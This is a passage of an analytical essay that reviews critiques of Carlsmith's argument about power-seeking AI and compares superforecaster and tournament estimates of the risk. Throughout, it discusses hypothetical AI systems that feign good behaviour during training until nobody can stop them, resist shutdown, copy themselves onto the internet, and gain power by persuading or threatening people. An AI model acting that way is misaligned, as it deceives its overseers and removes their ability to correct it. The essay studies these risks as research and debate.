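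Aschenbrenner made a more modest version of this argument. He expected developers to fix ordinary alignment problems, such as getting a system to do roughly what its users want in the near future, because an AI that fails at this is useless. But commercial pressure doesn't fix failures that customers can't see and that don't make a system less useful before it is deployed, most obviously deception.

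The development of AI so far counts against Wallace's view. Developers have built very capable language models by training them on huge amounts of data, and even current models remain hard to interpret, as Thorstad acknowledges. Wallace could reply that none of these models is an APS system yet, and that building one will require the understanding he has in mind. But capability is clearly already far ahead of understanding, which is the pattern Carlsmith assumes in his premise.

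### Whether a flawed objective leads to power-seeking

In Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence, flawed objectives lead to power-seeking on at least some inputs. Garfinkel accepts a related but more abstract claim, that for the vast majority of objectives someone could define over a detailed model of the world, the best strategy includes harmful ways of getting power. But he argues that developers don't choose objectives at random, and he can easily imagine a competent planner with a flaw that has nothing to do with power.

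He describes a system whose trainers want it to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything close to violence, so the system learns to rate violent plans very badly. But the training environment has only one fire exit, and the system learns to avoid just that door. In a new building, it will walk through fire exits but still refuse to hurt anyone. Its objectives are flawed, yet it doesn't seek power. Carlsmith had suggested that such a system would have to overlook what power could do for it, but this one only has to rate plans that involve seizing power badly.

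Carlsmith found the example useful. He conceded that giving too little weight to fire exits doesn't look like the sort of flaw that creates a reason to seek power. He roughly distinguished objectives about outcomes, which do seem closely tied to power, from objectives that rule out certain ways of acting. He had meant his claim to cover both. The concession matters because the traditional argument is that objectives are hard to get exactly right and that anything less leads to power-seeking, and Garfinkel's system is a counterexample to the second claim. Carlsmith agreed that it might be better to ask directly how hard it is to prevent power-seeking.

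Garfinkel also distrusts the word "objectives", because it makes people picture something single-minded. He points to human couch potatoes, who plan and understand the world well enough to know what power is, yet mostly stay at home and play video games. If building a system like that meant choosing objectives that cancel out when the system pursues each as hard as possible, it would be like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stays put, but nobody thinks couch potatoes work that way. Carlsmith answered that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the relevant comparison is a couch potato who also outperforms the best humans at science, strategy and hacking. But he granted that plenty of excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects.

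A more fundamental objection is that instrumental convergence, meaning that an action is useful for most goals, has little bearing on how hard it is to train a system not to take that action. Garfinkel imagines a toy car that can either leave its engine off or switch it on and choose among several speeds. Almost every path the car could take requires the engine, so switching it on is the right first move for almost every goal. Adding thousands of finer speed settings would make the engine useful for an even larger share of possible goals, but training the car to leave it off would be exactly as easy as before, because the trainers just give negative feedback whenever it starts.

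Real systems could seek power in far more ways than a toy car, and trainers can't penalise all of them in advance. A system that has only seen exits marked in green paint might go through one marked in red. Garfinkel grants this, but thinks that a system consistently penalised for coercion would conquer the world only if its training failed to generalise on an extremely large scale. He doesn't think mistaken feedback would lead to conquest either. People once rewarded a robot that only looked as if it was grasping an object, but there are many stages between a helpful personal assistant and a successful conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding the system through those stages.

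Carlsmith replied that he was worried about good behaviour that comes from bad thinking, and not much about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour. Suppose developers train a system to do science, and early on it comes to want to learn as much science as possible. If it can plan and understands its situation, it may work out that hurting people for the sake of research would get it stopped, and that it will learn more by behaving well until nobody can stop it. After that, the developers keep rewarding it for good behaviour, and its underlying objective stays the same. The clumsy attempts at conquest that Garfinkel described never appear, because the system has worked out, without trying them, that they would fail.

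This reply answers the objection, and it relies on Garfinkel's own point that planning can hide what a system is learning. But it makes the case for Alignment Difficulty depend heavily on one kind of story. Carlsmith acknowledges this, calling the story quite specific and asking whether the system would acquire such an objective at all. He adds that he would feel a lot better if he knew that this kind of deception would never occur.

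Garfinkel proposes making AI systems react to harmful ways of getting power as most people react to the thought of killing an acquaintance for gain: "Well, I'm not going to do that." Carlsmith counts this among his main reasons for optimism, but he doubts whether the aversion would hold as systems become more capable and whether trainers could define it well enough. For example, a system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead. Trainers also can't penalise everything that looks like seeking power, because they want AI systems to do some things that slightly resemble it, such as staying in working order and learning new facts.

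Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about what evolution implies for AI. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans don't particularly aim at that. Few men, for example, donate sperm whenever they can. Carlsmith uses this to show that selecting a system for something doesn't necessarily make it want that thing. Garfinkel thought it would have been more worrying if humans did care only about spreading their genes, because trained AI systems might then inevitably care only about preserving their own parameters. Carlsmith couldn't see why that would follow, and he is right on this point.

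Garfinkel is more convincing about why humans want power. He recalls high-end estimates of historical violence by which the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Evolution often rewarded violence and control, while AI developers would almost never reward a killing and might regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. If humans have learned to treat much violence as close to unthinkable despite that history, an AI that was almost never rewarded for violence might do so more reliably. Human ambition is therefore poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because we would expect it whether or not the thesis were true.

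Garfinkel observes that some technologies are naturally prone to certain failures and not others. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but trousers don't explode however one sensibly makes them. He considers it an open question whether AI killing everyone is more like the plane crash or the exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the comparison and accepted that if instrumental convergence is false, "things are really looking up".

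### The stronger thesis that Thorstad says the argument needs

By Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad's review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and Thorstad has since explained in detail what such an argument would have to prove. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: there are several things that would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
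- *Goal Pursuit*: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity and amount to an existential catastrophe.

Only the last of these three claims is enough to reach Carlsmith's final premises, and it is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque supports Goal Pursuit, but we can't infer from it how many people would kill for the money.

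Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would seek power. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe to maximise the total value it gets from them. It will drain a region it doesn't value if it can use the resources better elsewhere. In another model, Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to show that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems like these.

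Thorstad calls one problem *premise shifting*, meaning that the theorems prove something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, such as that agents have some incentive to keep their options open. The *wise fool problem* is that the agents are clever enough to defeat humanity but so simple in other respects that they can hardly represent a reason not to. *Designer neutrality* means that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, so we can't use them to predict what will happen when those people make deliberate choices. *Threat durability* is the requirement that a danger have no easy technical fix, and some of the modelled dangers fail it because they have one. *Amorality* is the limitation that many of the theorems are about agents without much moral understanding or motivation.

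The point about designers has support from decision theory. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* examines what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. Thorstad takes from this work that if we assume little about the designers, Goal Pursuit holds only for keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. None of those is the same as taking over. The amorality challenge is weaker than it looks, at least against Carlsmith, who already assumes that a capable system will understand what people want but doubts that it will care. Thorstad fairly replies that proponents must argue for this doubt rather than assume it.

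The theorems are not the only defense of the thesis. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad examines the informal argument that Carlsmith relies on, which goes from misalignment to power-seeking. He points out that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires much more drastic misalignment, in which systems either give far too little weight to disempowering humanity or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs humanity's loss of control.

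The standard examples of flawed training don't come close to this. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. In a hypothetical from Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would do this, and it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

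The GPT-4o test is weak evidence. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical shows that it can produce the answer a decent person would give, and a system of the kind Carlsmith describes would give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would have no reason to announce it. The test does count against Russell's machine, which follows its instructions so literally that it can't identify the tumours as a problem. Thorstad is also right that the step from some misalignment to catastrophic misalignment needs a separate argument, but showing that a thesis lacks a proof doesn't show that it is false. His papers are good reason to treat Alignment Difficulty as an open question, and someone who does so might give it 15%, like Garfinkel, or 50%, but the papers don't justify a figure close to the 0.1% in his review.

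Carlsmith has since conceded much of this in an online exchange with a different critic. He counts the discussion of instrumental convergence among the weakest parts of his report and cites Garfinkel's review as one example of this criticism. He now thinks the problem is that his thesis concerns what a system would do on *some* inputs, and almost any human would also grab power in some circumstances. Whether an AI does so in the circumstances it actually meets depends on the combination of its objectives, capabilities, options and chances of getting away with it.

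Carlsmith still thinks something close to the classic argument works for systems that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For weaker systems, he sees a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier, but no clean argument. The rest of his case therefore depends more on how easily an AI could take over, the question Aschenbrenner had pressed from the start.

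### Whether people could correct the failures

Aschenbrenner argues that the world is already full of powerful agents with bad objectives. His examples are China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military in the world and is probably seeking power, and Amazon, which he says isn't especially well aligned with human interests either. He thinks competition and law keep such agents in check, and he expects them to do the same with AI. An APS system would appear in a world with many other capable AI systems, which would help people stop it if it started causing havoc. He thinks this would fail only if one system got far ahead of everyone else, or if many systems deceived people for years in a highly correlated way.

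Carlsmith replied that AI systems can hold one another in check without leaving humans any power. People compete with each other, and no single person has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagines a world of very powerful AI systems that each maximise clicks on a different website. Even if they were so evenly matched that none of them won, humans would still lose. Competition protects people only if they and the tools they control are among the competitors.

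The chimpanzee example refutes the claim that having many AI systems is enough to keep humans safe, but it doesn't show that humans would fall that far behind. Human institutions are much more formidable than any single human, which is why Aschenbrenner chose an example with 1.4 billion people. Carlsmith thinks he and Aschenbrenner differ mainly over how far humans could get *without* aligned APS systems, using ordinary AI tools, cybersecurity, existing armies and control over computing power. He regards these as temporary fixes at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

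They argued about several of these defences in detail:

- *Defensive AI.* Aschenbrenner expected narrow but very advanced cyber-defence systems to stop a rogue AI from hacking its way to power. Carlsmith agreed that this would be a great help, but thought that attackers might keep the advantage, and that an AI could also gain power by persuading, paying or threatening people.
- *Setting one AI against another.* Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell a system to fight another system, as the American and Chinese militaries would surely do with theirs. Carlsmith answered that a misaligned system will try to grab power on some inputs, and that anyone who wants it to win the fight has a reason to give it more resources and freedom.
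- *Computing power.* Aschenbrenner would send the US Navy to intercept shipments of chips, and missiles to destroy the data centres. Carlsmith pointed out that training takes most of the computing power, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's supply. It might also hide, or operate under the protection of a company or a government.

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that so many different systems would all fail together. Carlsmith separated three things this could mean. He expects misalignment to be correlated, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also expects a lot of deception, but no joint plan behind it. He doesn't assume that the systems would cooperate with each other. He expects complicated bargaining between humans and AI systems that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful,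 and finds some comfort in that.

This is a good answer about misalignment, because a shared gap in knowledge would affect everyone. It's weaker on what happens afterwards, because rivals with no joint plan have reasons to expose one another. Carlsmith thinks people should try to give them such reasons, but classes this as another temporary fix. According to Carlsmith's summary, Levinstein asked for more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to the advantages humans have other than intelligence. The six premises allow for both kinds of system. Aligned systems are much harder to build under the Alignment Difficulty premise, but cautious developers could still build some. The outcome would depend on how many aligned systems there were and how much weaker their extra safety made them.

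Levinstein also suggested that people might hand over power voluntarily, which is close to the scenario that Aschenbrenner took most seriously. In it, AI systems behave perfectly for ten years while governments give them control of everything, including the armed forces, and the systems then reveal that they were pretending. Aschenbrenner still thought this unlikely, because the systems would have to fool every testing team and every rival power. Carlsmith agreed that nothing so neat was likely. He expects AI systems to *take* much of their power, in steps too small to provoke a decisive response. For example, the world may simply live with a system that copies itself onto the internet and quietly makes money there. He wasn't sure that disempowerment requires deception, since some people will knowingly use a power-seeking system if it is profitable enough. His list of reasons why they might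 do so moved Garfinkel more than anything else in the report.

Much of the optimism about correction relies on warning shots, which are early failures serious enough to frighten people but not final. Aschenbrenner could imagine one leading to a moratorium on APS systems while researchers used narrower AI to solve alignment. He thinks societies are, if anything, much too cautious about new technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over tiny risks, and no country in 2020 ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, although such trials might have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. Anonymous 1, who gave High-Impact Failures a probability of only 10%, also expected warnings and feedback to prevent them. This reviewer objected to comparisons with climate change, because far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able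 to build APS systems.

The pessimists doubted both that the warnings would come and that anyone would heed them. According to Carlsmith, Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways suitable ones might fail to occur. Soares thought only systems within a narrow range of capability would cause a failure that was very damaging but still correctable. Carlsmith made nearly the same point to Aschenbrenner, that a system would have to be dangerous enough to cause a worldwide halt to a hugely profitable industry, but not dangerous enough to succeed.

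Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses COVID-19 as evidence that governments wouldn't respond well even to a clear warning. The pandemic was a warning about biological risks, and he thinks the response fell far short of what would be needed to manage the next, possibly worse, pandemic. He considers the counterargument that governments would do better if the people urging a sensible response held more senior positions.

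The same pandemic serves as evidence of both too much caution and too little, and the two readings are compatible. Regulators were strict about vaccines, where any harm would be visible and blamed on them, while governments did much less about the risk of a worse pandemic that nobody had yet seen. Carlsmith's counterexample to Aschenbrenner, that gain-of-function research continued even though it can make viruses more dangerous, also fits this pattern. If the early failures of AI are obvious and easy to trace to a product, Aschenbrenner's vaccine example is the better guide. If they are ambiguous or cause harm gradually, Soares is probably right. In that case, Anonymous 1's point matters a good deal, because a handful of developers can agree to stop much more easily than thousands can.

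Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate variable in the argument. This would have helped, because they affect both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, so a reviewer who trusts in them could count them twice. Garfinkel also had trouble estimating these two premises separately. A trillion dollars of damage might mean wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic or just a policy that slows growth, and humanity would be much closer to losing control in some of these cases than in others. Carlsmith admitted the ambiguity and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything.

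### Whether a future run by AI would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner gave Catastrophe only 50%, against Carlsmith's 95%. He reasons that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives and would probably win, as they did against the Nazis. An AI that took over anyway would probably have flaws too mild for people to bother resisting. His example is an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but neglects opera. He thinks the typical outcome would be more like the wrong party winning an election than a conquest.

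Carlsmith disagreed about who ends up in charge in these scenarios. He thinks that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people wanted to stop what was happening and couldn't. He also doubts that the GDP maximiser is mild. GDP and human welfare go together now, but an AI that pushed GDP as high as possible might well break the connection. The argument about subtle flaws therefore adds little to the argument about correction. Only someone who thinks people can stop any AI they really object to will see a reason to expect the winners to be mild, and that person will already agree with Aschenbrenner about correction.

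Aschenbrenner separately argued that evolution, though crude, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same for AI, and that a smarter AI might know better than we do what is right. Carlsmith was unsympathetic. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and he thinks the values worth pursuing depend on what humans happen to care about. He asked whether Aschenbrenner expected a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with anything like human morality, and if not, whether he had no preference between its values and his own. This disagreement is about moral philosophy, and evidence about AI is unlikely to resolve it.

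Tarsney and Garfinkel gave reasons to doubt the premise that don't assume AI would discover moral truths. According to Carlsmith's summary, Tarsney thought it plausible that humans in these scenarios should have given the AI systems power but failed to. Garfinkel suggested that humans might treat conscious AI systems as slaves, create ones that suffer, or keep their numbers far below what would be best. Since people are unlikely to give up control on purpose, losing it by accident could be an improvement. He also imagined an AI resembling a benign dictator, which cares about welfare and inequality and merely refuses to let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith replied that this isn't the kind of disempowerment he means if people remain free to use plenty of resources as they wish.

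That reply excludes the benign dictator by definition, but it doesn't address the possibility that humans would run the future badly. Carlsmith noted in his report that AI systems might have moral status and that it may eventually be right to give them power deliberately. In giving 95%, he assumes that AI systems gaining power is much more likely to go well if people choose it than if it happens by accident. That seems reasonable, but so do 80% and 75%, the figures that Tarsney and Garfinkel gave.

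Aschenbrenner's 50% for Catastrophe is harder to accept. He says that his 20% for Disempowerment mostly covers catastrophic cases and leaves out takeovers by mildly flawed systems. He shouldn't discount for those milder cases again under Catastrophe, so only his argument about better values can still support a lower figure there. If he had used Carlsmith's 95% instead of 50%, his overall estimate would have been about 1%.

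## How superforecasters judged the same report

Good Judgment's superforecasters put the risk at 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, which cover whether people would build APS systems and whether alignment would be hard. Their overall estimate was lower because they were more doubtful about what would happen afterwards, above all about whether AI systems that had already done great damage would go on to take control from humanity permanently.

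The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, which had a contract with Good Judgment in 2020, took over the funding. The 21 superforecasters answered nearly the same survey as the twelve earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Seventeen let it publish their written reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts.

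### From 21 separate answers to one aggregate

The superforecasters first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then posted the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round. The aggregate is the median of everyone's most recent forecasts at that point.

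The table below compares the superforecasters' figures from both rounds with Carlsmith's and with the medians of the ten earlier reviewers whose answers are comparable. The last column shows the superforecasters' final figure divided by Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten earlier reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Ratio to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
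| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% | 1.45 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 64% | 30% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.13 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 76.5% | 40% | 0.42 |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Overall estimate as stated | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.2 |

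The superforecasters' estimate for Disempowerment was one eighth of Carlsmith's, and this difference accounts for more of the gap between their overall probabilities than any other premise. Their lower estimates for High-Impact Failures and Catastrophe each reduce the overall probability by a factor of about two and a half, and their higher estimates for the first three premises together double it.

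Multiplying the superforecasters' estimates for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that misaligned power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 13.5% from Carlsmith's figures. Most of the disagreement comes from the last two premises, which multiply to 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters put Alignment Difficulty at 58%, about the same as the earlier reviewers' 57.5%, so their lower estimates don't come from greater optimism about the technical problem.

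Between September and May, the forecasters read one another's arguments, new people joined, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The published medians don't show how much each change affected the estimates, though the releases may explain part of the rise in Timelines. The overall estimate more than tripled during those months, even though the medians for the last three premises all fell.

### Where the doubts fell

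The superforecasters agreed much more about where the argument was weak than the twelve earlier reviewers, who had doubted it at many different points. In September, before they had discussed anything, 13 of the 21 superforecasters gave Disempowerment their lowest or joint-lowest probability. Only two went above Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, and only two went above his figure for High-Impact Failures. Three of the 21 gave a definite overall estimate higher than his 5%, two matched it, and one answered "20% or around 0%".

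The AI experts gave a higher median probability than the non-experts for Alignment Difficulty (65% against 40%) but a lower one for High-Impact Failures (13.5% against 40%). The two groups nearly agreed on Disempowerment, at 13.5% and 15%, so doubt about that premise doesn't come only from people who know little about AI.

Someone who thinks alignment will be very hard but deployed systems will hardly ever do serious damage must expect developers to hold back systems they can't trust, or people to catch problems early. One AI expert held an extreme form of this view, giving 100% for Incentives, 100% for Alignment Difficulty and 0.001% for High-Impact Failures. The last figure means a one in 100,000 chance that all the world's misaligned systems, over nearly half a century, will do total damage equal to about 1% of one year's economic output.

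It's hard to see what could justify that much confidence. A good forecasting record can't, because Brier scores barely differ between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.001% scores practically zero. A forecaster could give rare events a thousandth of their true probability, and their score would barely change until one occurred.

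The doubt about Disempowerment is easier to defend. Losing 1% of world output would amount to a bad year for the economy, and people usually respond to a disaster of that size by repairing the damage and changing the rules. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about correction, and he gave 20%. But the premise assumes that strategically capable systems have done the damage while seeking power, and that people have already failed to prevent it. Those systems would have reasons to resist the repairs. A figure of 5% means that people would avoid permanent disempowerment in 19 out of 20 such worlds, which is a lot to expect of institutions that had just failed so badly.

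Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already have in mind. He thinks successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging those weights, although weights are harder to argue about than reasons.

### Conditional probabilities and the gap between 0.2% and 1%

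Some of the low figures probably come from forecasters who didn't make each answer conditional on the earlier premises, as the survey required. One AI expert gave 67.5%, 72% and 70% for the first three premises, 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three, and 5% overall. If the six answers were conditional, they would multiply to 0.007%, about 1/700 of the expert's overall figure.

This forecaster's answers make much more sense if the last three are unconditional probabilities, rather than probabilities that assume the earlier premises are true. The probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 34%, so an unconditional 7% for High-Impact Failures becomes 21% given those premises. An unconditional 5% for Disempowerment becomes 71% once High-Impact Failures is also given. On this more likely reading, the forecaster is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Disempowerment, although the 5%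 read literally, as a conditional probability, is an eighth of his estimate.

Another AI expert's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, but the expert's overall estimate was 15%, the highest from anyone who gave a single number. The same correction would raise this expert's figure for Disempowerment from 15% to 37.5%. Correcting just these two forecasters' figures would raise the September median for Disempowerment from 13.5% to 20%. Others may have made the same mistake in a way that is harder to detect, particularly if they calculated their overall estimate by multiplying.

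The survey's added question about the multiple-stage fallacy asked the superforecasters to compare the product of their premise probabilities with their direct judgement. Thirteen of the 21 apparently got their overall estimate by multiplying, since it equals the product or comes very close to it, so their September numbers contain no separate direct judgement to compare. Two non-experts' overall estimates differed moderately from their products, one above (5% against 2.8%) and one below (12% against 16%). These answers give very little support to the suspicion that multiplying biases estimates downward.

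The aggregate looks like stronger evidence for it, because the final medians multiply to 0.2% and the median overall estimate was 1%. But a gap like this can appear even when every forecaster multiplies correctly, because the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
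|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Person B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Person C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians for the premises multiply to 4%, but the median product is 18%. If Person C had given 90% for both premises, the medians would multiply to 81% and the median product would still be 18%. So the product of the medians can be lower or higher than the median product, depending on whether most people doubt each premise or only a few do.

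The superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9% in September, three times their median overall estimate of 0.3%, and by May they multiplied to only a fifth of the median overall estimate. Some forecasters may have come to trust their direct judgement over their multiplied figure, but multiplying medians could also produce this reversal, as could differences in who answered which question.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is hard to reconcile with their 5% for Disempowerment. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, so the last two would also have to multiply to nearly 10% to give 1% overall. That would require a Disempowerment estimate of about 24% if Catastrophe is at the superforecasters' 40%, or about 10% if it is at Carlsmith's 95%. Both figures are well below Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, so the superforecasters still doubted this premise more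 than he did, but the gap is probably smaller than the one between 5% and 40%.

### A premise that is partly about ethics

The superforecasters' 40% for Catastrophe is also far below Carlsmith's 95%, but he gives it less weight than their other figures. He sees little reason to defer to forecasters on whether permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI would be an existential catastrophe, which he considers substantially a question of philosophy and ethics. He is largely right, because a record of predicting elections and wars doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a future run by AI systems could be good. But the premise is partly empirical, since it also depends on what such systems would do with their power and how people would live under them.

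The September answers suggest that the forecasters interpreted the question differently. Of the twenty who gave a usable number, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. The median was 20% among AI experts and 96.5% among non-experts, though it isn't obvious why knowing more about AI would make someone so much less worried about humans permanently losing control.

A forecaster could arrive at a low number in at least three ways. They might think that AI rule could turn out well, which is the ethical judgement Carlsmith has in mind. They might take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, and expect people to survive without power. Or they might estimate the chance of the whole catastrophe as seen from today, as the AI expert who wrote 7%, 5% and 6% probably did. Another AI expert gave 0.1% each for Disempowerment and Catastrophe, and multiplied through to get an overall estimate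 of about one in 11 million. Taken literally, the 0.1% for Catastrophe means this person thought humanity would almost certainly be fine after losing all control to AI.

The median of a group split like this can move a long way even if few people change their minds. If three more forecasters had given 20% or less in September, the median for Catastrophe would have dropped from 76.5% to 50%, so the newcomers could have caused much of the fall to 40% by May. The superforecasters' 40% for Catastrophe lowers the product less than their doubt about Disempowerment does. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% and keeping their other medians raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

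### The forecasts for artificial general intelligence

Good Judgment also asked for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that didn't use Carlsmith's premises. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The superforecasters gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed because it lost control of AGI.

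The questions closely follow propositions that the Future Fund published as its own views in 2022. The Fund put the probability of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so it expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did but agreed with them about the end of the century. It put the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 at 15%, without the 2200 deadline in the superforecasters' question. It offered prizes for arguments that would move this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and the superforecasters' 6% is just below the lower threshold.

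Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200. This is compatible with a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 through the six premises, because the 2.4% covers 130 more years and doesn't require every premise to hold. It also suggests that the superforecasters' views about AI risk were closer to their stated 1% than to the 0.2% from multiplying their medians.

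The superforecasters' two timelines are harder to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. Carlsmith points out that the forecasts are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at *some* powerful tasks, and Timelines requires only that people could afford to build one, whereas the other question was whether AGI would exist. If the existence of AGI would mean that APS systems are feasible, the two forecasts imply that, given feasible APS systems in 2070, there is a 50% chance that AGI still doesn't exist.

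The superforecasters considered AGI by 2100 less likely than APS systems by 2070, so they must have expected AGI to lag APS systems by decades in many cases. During that time, people could build a system that outplans them in science, hacking or strategy, but they would have no AI able to do most other intellectual work. It would be strange for this to last long, and it is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' 90% for Incentives, since a system that excels at research or engineering could presumably help to build its successor.

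Their AGI forecast wasn't unusual among superforecasters at the time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. A straight line between those two points gives 43% by 2070, so the 80% for APS systems is the more surprising figure.

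The forecasters may have counted fairly weak systems as APS systems. One AI expert submitted two sets of forecasts because the answers depended on how one defined strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet. Several earlier reviewers had also found the definition unclear. Carlsmith had warned in his report that some systems above his threshold might not be very threatening. A forecaster who pictures such systems will naturally think they are likely by 2070 and unlikely to disempower anyone. Someone who pictures much more formidable systems should give a lower probability for Timelines and a higher one for Disempowerment.

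## How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked and what it found

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the organisers asked participants how likely various disasters were and left them to find their own reasons. Good Judgment's forecasters had worked through Carlsmith's six premises one at a time, but the XPT's results can't show directly which premises its participants doubted. The results do allow a comparison that the reviews couldn't make, between people who study a danger professionally and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Both groups answered the same questions, then spent months trying to change each other's minds.

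In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run the tournament. Toby Ord's recent book, *The Precipice*, included a table of his own estimates for each existential risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that many people cited this table although it was one philosopher's opinion, and that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what experts thought. They also knew that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. Forecasters learn slowly, if ever, whether they were right about such risks, and good early signs of a distant disaster are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

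### Recruitment and the four stages

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these two counts the other way round, but she also reports answers from 88 superforecasters on AI, so this must be a slip.)

To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, asked colleagues to forward the invitation, and posted the public form *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* online. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled any disagreements. The organisers accepted more experts on AI than on climate change because the tournament had more questions about AI.

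Every participant had to forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction.

The tournament had four stages:

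1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and decided whether they contained anything new.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and by the end they had written more than five million words. Team-mates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

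### Paying for forecasts about 2100

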